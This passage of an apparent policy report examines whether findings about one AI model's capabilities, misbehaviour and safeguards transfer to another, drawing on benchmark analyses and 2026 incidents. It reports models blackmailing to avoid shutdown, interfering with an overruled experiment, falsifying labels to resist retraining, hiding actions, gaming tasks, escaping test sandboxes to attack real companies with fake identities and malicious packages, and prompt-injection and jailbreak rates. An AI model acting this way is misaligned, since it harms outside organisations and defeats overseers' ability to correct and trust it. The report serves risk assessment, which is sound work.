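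Models from different companies can also have different strengths when their general scores are equal. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed as a way to rank models, to 39 benchmarks. The first component is essentially general ability and accounts for about half of the variance in the scores. The second is much smaller and barely distinguishable from chance. Models rank high on it if they are good at office and computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

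The remaining components looked like noise, but variance that the general score can't explain, whatever its source, leaves N's provider uncertain about N. The analysis also had to fill in missing scores from similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. None of the 12 benchmarks with most of the weight in the first component tests hacking or laboratory work with pathogens, though one consists of graduate-level science questions.

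Researchers don't agree on how many separate abilities benchmark scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilic found only one. The blog relates the conflict to test collections that don't cover enough kinds of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a set of notes on an Epoch AI paper, reports that a single benchmark typically explained 62 percent of the variation in METR's time horizon, less than an index combining benchmarks did. Some single benchmarks did better than the index, but each of those shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so their advantage was probably due to chance.

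Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that is right, a model's skill at hacking depends a good deal on whether its developer trained it for hacking or closely related work. N's provider knows whether N and P had such training but can only guess about C.

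Leading models from different companies have scored similarly on hacking tests. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6 percent.

Two models from the same company can differ much more on some tasks than on others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models, reports that Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 percent, essentially no improvement over Sol. A provider that knew only the evasion results would have badly underestimated Astra's gain on attack scenarios, although both concern hacking.

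On a hard task, a gap like this can mean that one model always succeeds and another never does. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol never succeeded.

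Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives three reasons for caution: the models ran without safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. These conditions matter a lot when applying the results to real networks, but less when comparing models. N's provider would have been wrong, as AISI was, to infer from Sol's failures that a somewhat stronger model was unlikely to succeed.

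If a model whose general score is no higher than N's can do something dangerous, N probably can too, and the provider should test for it. A success by that model is stronger evidence about N than a failure, because N may still succeed where the other model fails.

### Behaviour

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. The researchers placed each model in invented situations where it could reach its goals only by doing harm. In one, a model could prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing an executive, and leading models did so in 65 to 96 percent of runs, according to VentureBeat. The researchers concluded that the consistency across models was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach" (Fortune, 2025).

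AISI found similar consistency in cheating, a more ordinary behaviour. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same hacking tasks and counted how often they tried to achieve the goal through a prohibited or out-of-scope action (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, with the highest less than twice the lowest. A provider that knew only that C sometimes cheats could reasonably expect the same of N.

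The models differ far more when a test concerns something more specific. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested 14 models from six developers. An automated auditor played the users and the surroundings, and another model, GPT-5.5, sorted most of the results. In two of the scenarios, each model had 20 runs:

- In the laboratory scenario, the model works as a research agent and has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent to training. Its managers have overruled it. The researchers counted how often it blocked or altered the experiment without permission.
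- In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failing company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers counted how often the model tampered with company records that could be evidence against him.

In a separate experiment, the model had to label conversations in which another model had refused an order. According to the instructions, an accurate label would be used to train away such refusals. The researchers counted false labels across 90 attempts.

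| Model | Interfered with the experiment (20 runs) | Tampered with records (20 runs) | Gave a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 17 | 14% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered most often and gave the fewest false labels, while Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with records but gave the most false labels. Across the 12 models that went through both scenarios, the rank correlation between interfering and tampering is slightly below zero, compared with Epoch AI's 0.68 for capability benchmarks from different categories. The result makes some sense, since an obedient model is more likely to falsify records on request and less likely to defy its managers. It also means no general behaviour score is comparable to a general capability score.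 If N and C cheat equally often, N's provider has learned very little about whether N would falsify a client's accounts.

A low rate of misbehavior in one model isn't reassuring about another either. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that made particular models fail, mostly Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the laboratory scenario, and then ran the finished scenarios on the rest. The other models may fail in slightly different situations that nobody tried. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could also have done so by chance, with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models.

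Gemini 3.1 Pro hid 11 of its 19 interventions from the team. Kimi K2.6 hid one, and the other ten models hid none in 200 runs. But Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, far more often than the output of other companies' models, so its behaviour outside tests is harder to predict from these results.

Models in the same family share some tendencies. All five Claude models in the labelling experiment gave false labels in 62 to 86 percent of attempts, while the four from other companies did so in 1 to 14 percent. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that a false label would train refusals away, Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74 to 3 percent. Its false labels apparently served to protect behaviour that fit its values. The refusals all came from Sonnet 4.6 and concerned Claude models' values, so a test built around another company's values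 might produce the opposite pattern. For tendencies like this, N's provider would learn more from P than from C.

But a company can also change its models' behaviour quickly. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 percent of runs in Anthropic's 2025 test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so in the original scenario, although its rate rose to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the internal signals it used to recognise a test. A provider assessing current Claude models would therefore overstate the risk if it cited the Opus 4 result, and somewhat understate it if it cited only Sonnet 4.5's rate of zero.

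### One failure, very different rates

In 2026 AISI observed the same unusual failure, unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in models from two companies. In July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

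The totals need adjusting for the number of runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). Sol took both of its unsanctioned actions in 1 of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, chance alone would put Mythos 5 this far ahead of Sol only about 2 percent of the time. The figures support the claim that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour in that exercise, but they aren't enough to tell by how much.

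In September AISI reported on a simulation with no connection to real systems, again with the cyber filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Like Mythos 5, Astra created fake identities to deceive the developers. Astra still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to state which systems were in scope, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

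This type of failure appeared in models from two companies, but its frequency ranged from 0 to 29 percent among three models from one company. Because of the July incident, N's provider should test N for supply-chain attacks, but it can't use Mythos 5's rate to estimate N's. AISI concluded that past incidents are valuable for designing tests, but a full assessment also has to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

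Even the ranking of two models can depend on who tests them. AISI found that Astra attacked more often than Sol. OpenAI reported that, in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Security vendor Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives one of OpenAI's comparisons, in which Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

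Both findings can be true, because OpenAI counted many kinds of violation over a large number of tasks, while AISI looked for one kind in a situation designed to bring it out. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol in OpenAI's tests, even though it had fewer flags overall. If N's provider wanted to use Sol as a reference for Astra, one set of results could support that choice and the other would clearly count against it. The condition on known differences in Appendix 2 would require the provider to take the contrary results seriously.

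iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports newer results from the safety company Gray Swan, which cover more developers. They measure how often models engaged in reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to get a high score without doing the task. Over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In AISI's earlier hacking tests, OpenAI's models had cheated somewhat more often than Anthropic's. The two results don't contradict each other, because Gray Swan's cover newer models and the definitions differ, but a company's results on one test are a poor guide to how its next model will do on another.

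### Safeguards

Findings about safeguards carry over least well because many safeguards aren't part of the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with fewer safeguards on Mythos. Any finding about what Mythos knows also applies to Fable, but a finding about how easily a criminal could get that knowledge out of Mythos doesn't.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between the model AISI tested on Zero Energy and the one it sells. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports the company's explanation that AISI tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has tighter controls on risky cyber help and allows wider access only after extra vetting. For N's provider, AISI's result is good evidence of the model's cyber ability but weak evidence of what an ordinary customer can do with it.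 Someone who stole the parameters would face none of the controls on OpenAI's servers.

Results differ widely between companies. Gray Swan also measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These models aren't equally capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards. But ability alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, given that GLM-5.2's safety lagged far behind its capability.

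The figures for 15 attacks can be converted to a rate per attack. If q is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds and each attack has the same independent chance p, then:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/15)

The value of p is about 0.16 percent for Argon, 6.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 17 percent for Nemotron. On this measure, Nemotron is about 110 times as vulnerable as Argon. The ratio of 41 is lower because a rate near 100 percent can't rise much further. Real attackers learn from their failures, so these estimates are only approximate.

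Safeguards also change from one generation to the next. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies. Applying the older generation's result to the newer one would have made its safeguards look much weaker than they were.

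Attack methods do carry over. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the technique works on several companies' filters, N's provider has good reason to try it on N, whatever it knows about the strength of N's filter. It should do so before release, because N's users will learn about a published technique.

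Developers of open-weight models can build a safeguard into the parameters by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this on biological models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once someone trained the model further. A finding that W refuses dangerous requests therefore applies to W as its maker published it, and the copies people use may behave differently.

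### Why findings carry over at all

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so their models learn some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. Counting all agreement would have exaggerated the similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. The errors were substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models.

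If two models each pick at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they will choose the same one a third of the time, so only agreement above that level suggests a shared cause. Some of this extra agreement may come from the questions, if one wrong answer is especially tempting or the official answer is mistaken. The cause matters less to N's provider than the fact that, as models improve, a mistake in a strong rival becomes a better reason to look for the same mistake in N.

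Shared errors also reduce the value of agreement. Suppose ten rival models all gave little help with biological weapons, and N's provider takes this as ten pieces of evidence that N will do the same. If the results have an average correlation of ρ, then k of them are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the ten results are equivalent to about 1.8 independent results, and adding more rivals could not raise that number above 2. The same problem arises when a provider uses another company's model to grade N's answers, because the grader will miss the mistakes that both models make.

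The overlap is much smaller when a task has many possible answers. In a test by the security firm Echo, Claude Mythos 5.1, Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same open-source code for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that all three flagged only one of 121 possible issues, two models agreed on 20, and the other 100 each came from a single model. Each model ran only once and might have found different flaws on a second run, so part of the disagreement may be chance. Even so, models with similar scores on a hacking benchmark may be able to attack quite different targets. If C misses a flaw, that is not evidence that N will miss it too.

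Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, links the two more directly. If W's maker had trained W on C's answers, W could have picked up C's errors and habits along with its knowledge, and a warning about C would be a strong reason to check W. W would not inherit the filters on C's servers, and it would pick up C's refusals only if the training answers included them. Skills would carry over unevenly, as The Decoder suspected in the case of Kimi K3. N's provider usually can't tell whether one rival model was distilled from another, but it knows whether it trained N on P's outputs. If it did, it should test N for every known fault of P.

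Different models can also be used under the same conditions. AISI attributes the July incident partly to open internet access, a hard task and, in some runs, a faulty prompt that made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. None of these conditions is specific to Mythos 5, so any provider can recreate them and see what its own model does. If customers are likely to give N impossible tasks and internet access, the finding about those conditions matters more for N than the finding about Mythos 5.

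### What carries over, and how well

The ratings below are judgements based on the studies in this section, and they assume that N has about the same general ability as the other model.

| Finding about another model | Does it hold for N? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It scores well on a test of one skill | Usually, less so in another field | Epoch AI: median rank correlation 0.68 across categories, 0.79 within one |
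| It fails at a hard task | Not reliably, especially if N is somewhat stronger | Help Net Security: Sol never solved Zero Energy, and both Astra models did so in every completed run |
| It shows a type of misbehaviour | Often enough that the provider should test for it | The Decoder: all five models cheated; Anthropic: harmful behaviour across 16 models |
| It misbehaves at a certain rate | No, even if the same company made both | Help Net Security: 0, 6.3 and 29.2 percent for three OpenAI models |
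| It did not misbehave in a test | Hardly at all | Lynch and colleagues: scenarios fitted to other models, 20 runs each |
| Its safeguards resist misuse | No, the provider must test its own | iAfrica: successful prompt injection from 2.3 to 94.3 percent |
| A new method defeats its safeguards | Likely enough that the provider should try it | AISI: universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems |
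| It makes a particular factual mistake | More often if both models are accurate | *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*: shared wrong answers |
| It overlooks a particular software flaw | No | Infosecurity Magazine: three models agreed on 1 of 121 |

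## Learning from incidents at other providers

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations. N's provider was not involved in these incidents, but it must consider them when it assesses N, and its own tests may have some of the same faults.

### What the Code requires after a rival's incident

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, N's provider must consider incidents and near misses with similar models when it lists N's risks (Measure 2.1). They can also create two further duties:

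- The provider must reassess its safety framework if they probably mean that the risks of one of its own models are unacceptable (Measure 1.3).
- It must update N's Model Report if they give it reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting N's risks no longer holds (Measure 7.6).

Updating the report takes more work, because the provider has to go through the full risk process again.

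Measure 7.6 gives an incident with a similar model as an example of grounds for an update. The example illustrates a general condition, that something has seriously undermined the provider's justification, so not every such incident is a reason to update. If N's provider has already ruled out the cause in its own case, it can reasonably leave the report as it is, though it should record how it ruled the cause out.

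The Code defines a near miss broadly enough to include almost any lapse. Three US agencies published guidance with a narrower definition in October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a near miss under the guidance must have presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. N's provider could use this definition to decide which lapses to investigate first.

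The term "similar model" is harder to apply. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are put on the market, so a provider could argue that the prototype can't be a "similar model". That argument would be weak here because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved. But some incidents have causes unrelated to the model, such as a badly isolated test environment, which a company can have even if its model is nothing like Claude. Measure 3.1 covers such incidents because its methods for background research include reviews of past incidents.

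### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later and published a first account on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

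Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to start searching its own records for similar cases on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have gained internet access, and by 24 July it had identified three incidents involving six runs in total. The earliest dated from April. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

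All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, which also tests models for the other three companies. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular warned all the affected companies in late July. The dates suggest that Anthropic's review led to these warnings. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, citing the Guardian, instead links Irregular's warning to the Hugging Face breach. In either case, OpenAI's disclosure set off the events that led to the warnings.

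Meta and Google did not disclose their incidents publicly until journalists had reported them. The Information reported Meta's case before Meta confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). Meta confirmed it on 5 August (Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). Google confirmed its May incidents on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal.

| Company | What brought the case to light | How the models got online | What they did in real systems |
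|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's own investigation | They exploited an unknown flaw | Many carried on, but some refused to take part |
| Anthropic | Its own review after OpenAI's disclosure | Irregular's environment had an open connection | One model carried on, one decided that it was in a simulation, and one stopped |
| Meta | A press report | Irregular's environment had an open connection | It exploited a flaw in another company's systems |
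| Google | A press report | Irregular's environment had an open connection | It stopped in all three cases, according to Google |

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a separate OpenAI case at Irregular. A fictional target in the exercise had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. The same kind of coincidence led to four of Anthropic's six runs and one of Google's incidents.

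### What the causes had in common

A spokesperson for the contractor Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026)). SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's and Google's cases added less to the evidence than their number suggests, because the cases at Irregular mostly reflect one fault.

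The Hugging Face incident was a different failure, because the models there broke through real isolation. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts have two other causes in common.

One problem was that nobody was watching the tests closely enough. Anthropic writes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the open connection sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI, the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI had also seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

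The other is that the models often left the exercise when they couldn't complete their task. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target before it turned to real ones. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, since an agent that has solved its task has little reason to ask for help. But AISI also found that a hard task contributed to the unsanctioned actions in its own July exercise. N's provider therefore has good reason to test N on tasks that it can't solve.

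The companies explained their incidents differently. OpenAI named reward hacking and other misaligned behaviour as main causes, along with missing safeguards. Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had told the models they were offline. Google said Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment, because the model had stopped.

N's provider should look at the sequence of events in each incident, and not only at the company's classification of it. If it relied only on Anthropic's description, it would check its network connections and do nothing else. However, in all four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 continued the attack after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and Anthropic itself considers this behaviour less than ideal.

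### Testing N for the same faults

N's provider can break each incident down into mechanisms. For each mechanism, it asks whether N has the necessary capability and the same access, and whether the provider's own tests or customers create the same setting. It then tests N under those conditions and revises its estimate of the risk.

| Mechanism | What it requires | How N's provider can test for it |
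|---|---|---|
| A supposedly sealed environment has an open connection | Only basic hacking skills | Try to reach an outside server from inside, and search old logs for real addresses |
| The model breaks out through a flaw in shared software | The skill to find unknown flaws, and a service that is itself online | Run N in a copy of the environment whose only way out leads to a simulated internet |
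| The model carries on after learning that its target is real | A tendency to put the task first | Give N convincing evidence partway through that the target is real, and count how often it stops |

The open connection is the easiest to check, and N needs little skill to exploit one. Claude used weak passwords and other basic security flaws, and Gemini guessed a password. A provider might dismiss the Hugging Face case because it thinks N can't find unknown flaws, but that reason doesn't apply to Anthropic's case.

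The provider must also check environments that belong to others. If Irregular or another contractor tested N, the provider needs to know whether those runs used the faulty configuration. SC Media's commentary argues that contracts should guarantee the provider an answer even if the contractor discovers the fault months later. Without that guarantee, the provider would have to reconstruct what happened from its own transcripts. Anthropic did this quickly, which suggests that a provider with good records could complete such a check in days.

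A clearer prompt may not fix the problem. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But clear instructions did not always stop GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulation. N's provider should test N with both vague and clear prompts, because its customers will write both.

The results also depend on which safeguards are active. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. Anthropic says that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. These are the companies' claims about their own products, but they give N's provider a good reason to make separate estimates for internal testing without safeguards and for customers.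 The customer estimate matters more for N than for P, which lacks N's tools.

### Revising the estimate

Bayes' theorem can show how much a rival's incident should change the provider's estimate. Suppose N's provider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its test environment has an open connection that nobody has noticed. Then another company reports this fault. The provider judges that it would hear such a report with a probability of 0.6 if its own environment had the fault, and 0.2 if it did not. The new probability is:

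(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

A report of a fault at another company is more likely if N's environment has the same fault, but only because companies share suppliers, software and working habits. If the other company's fault came from something that N's provider doesn't use, the report would be equally likely whether or not N's environment had the fault, and the estimate would stay at 10 percent.

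The provider can't measure how likely the report would be with or without the fault, so it should try several values. If the report were twice as likely with the fault as without it, the estimate would rise to about 18 percent, and if it were ten times as likely, to about 53 percent. Both estimates justify a check that takes a few hours.

The check then changes the estimate much more than the rival's report did. Suppose the check finds 90 percent of open connections and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of an open connection falls from 25 to about 3 percent. The rival's report is therefore most useful for deciding what to check, and matters less once the provider has the result.

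The provider must not count the same evidence more than once. Anthropic, Meta and Google all used the same contractor, Irregular, and apparently had the same fault, so their reports are not independent. Treating them as independent, with each report three times as likely with the fault as without it, would raise the estimate from 10 to 75 percent. For a provider that has never worked with Irregular, the two later reports add little, and an estimate near 25 percent is more sensible. A provider that did use Irregular shouldn't rely on this calculation, because it can ask Irregular whether the fault affected its own runs.

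### What the reports leave out

Incident reports rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's post does, and something went wrong in six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to use because most of the reviewed runs may have taken place in properly sealed environments, where no model could have reached a real company. N's provider needs to know how often a model attacked real systems when the connection was open, and Anthropic's post does not give the number of such runs. If there were 60, the rate would be 10 percent. Irregular might have this information for all its customers, but its post-mortem of 14 August does not give the total number of incidents, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

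Anthropic's comparison of its own models has a similar weakness. The newest of the three was the only one that stopped because it concluded its target was real. Anthropic writes that this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more testing to be confident. The three models were working on different tasks and received different evidence that their targets were real, so the difference in behavior may not come from the models.

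Companies also choose what to disclose. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and the research organisation Redwood Research to investigate only the events of the Hugging Face incident from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the first message-board entry in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July. For those events, N's provider has to rely on OpenAI's account.

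Meta published even less. NPR's Huo Jingnan called its statement "very brief and vague" (Huo, 2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*). A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that the model had exploited a security vulnerability (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). N's provider can use this to check its network connections, but not to learn whether Meta's model recognised that its target was real.

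Press summaries can omit important details. ETV Bharat writes that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop once it realised that it was accessing real companies. That is true of Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's newest model did stop. N's provider should therefore use the companies' own reports where they exist.

Incidents that harm outsiders are more likely to become public than those a company contains. Google said it saw no need to announce its incidents because its model had stopped and caused no harm. Under the Code, an intrusion that causes no serious harm can still be a near miss. But other signatories can consider it only if they hear about it, and the Code does not require companies to publish near misses.

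The delays can also be long. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. He counts roughly 30 cases that the four companies disclosed between July and October, and estimates the real number is over 80. Only the disclosed cases are firm evidence, because the estimate is his own and his company sells security services.

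Silence is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose N's provider thinks there is a 25 percent chance that C's maker also had an open connection. It assumes that a company with this fault would stay silent 70 percent of the time, either because it hadn't noticed or because it chose not to publish, and that a company without the fault would have nothing to report. If C's maker says nothing, the probability falls only to about 19 percent. Google was silent for about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, and during that time its silence would have been an outsider's only reason to think it less likely than Meta to have this fault.

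Regulators could pass on some of what companies don't publish. The US guidance asks companies to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the government, and to give the public details as early as feasible where appropriate (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). In the EU, signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. They must later add an analysis of the root cause and any connected patterns, which may include data on near misses. Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office. The AI Office could therefore warn N's provider about a faulty contractor or a common software flaw without naming the company that reported it.

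## What providers do not disclose

The provider of a new model learns of a near miss at another provider only if someone reports it, and most other facts about that provider's model are just as hard to get. Paid queries and a system card usually don't show how the other provider built its model, what the model does with its filters off, or how hard the provider tried to bring out the model's abilities in tests.

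### What is missing and which way the error runs

| What N's provider can't see | Question it can't answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Does a finding about C hold for a model built differently? | N looks more like C than it is |
| Training compute and data | Is C's weakness in some field typical of models at its level? | N's risk looks too low |
| Results without safeguards | How much of C's clean record comes from its filters? | N's risk looks too low if its own filters are weaker |
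| Hidden reasoning | Did C behave well only because it recognised a test? | C looks safer than it is |
| Effort spent on elicitation | Can C do more than its published score suggests? | C looks less capable than it is |
| Unreported near misses | Has C really run without trouble? | C looks safer than it is |

Most of these gaps make C look less dangerous than it is. The effect on N's assessment depends on how N's provider uses C. If it uses C to identify risks that N may also pose, it will miss some and test N too little. If it treats C's published scores as the level that N must not exceed, scores that understate C's ability set that level too low. The provider may then lose an exemption it deserved, which costs it money but does not put anyone in danger.

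Two gaps in disclosure can lead to a provider getting an exemption it shouldn't have. If the maker of the reference model C doesn't disclose near misses, the provider of the new model N has no reasonable grounds to doubt that C is safe and may accept an unsafe model as its reference. And if C's training data included the test questions, C's score is too high, so N could pass the comparison despite being more capable than C.

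Findings about oversight depend heavily on architecture. For example, auditors might report that C writes out its plans in its chain of thought, where a monitor can catch them. If N does more of its reasoning in internal steps that never appear as text, this finding doesn't show that a monitor would catch N's plans. A similar problem arises even when the architectures match, because most of C's customers can't read its chain of thought.

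Another provider's model might do badly on virology tests because its maker removed virology papers from the training data. If the new model's provider didn't know this, it could conclude that models of that general ability pose little biological risk. The new model could be much more dangerous than its provider expects if its own training data included those papers.

### How much companies publish

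The longest-running measurement of these gaps is an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources used to build a company's flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

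The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. The drop overstates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 test was harder. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The 2025 edition also added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, still one of the top scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

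The index breaks the scores down by topic. The table gives the percentage of indicators that five companies met on the topics most relevant to N's provider.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information, including architecture | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 38 |
| Properties of the training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
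| Compute | 0 | 11 | 0 | 44 | 100 | 26 |
| Risks | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 32 |
| Mitigations | 80 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 37 |

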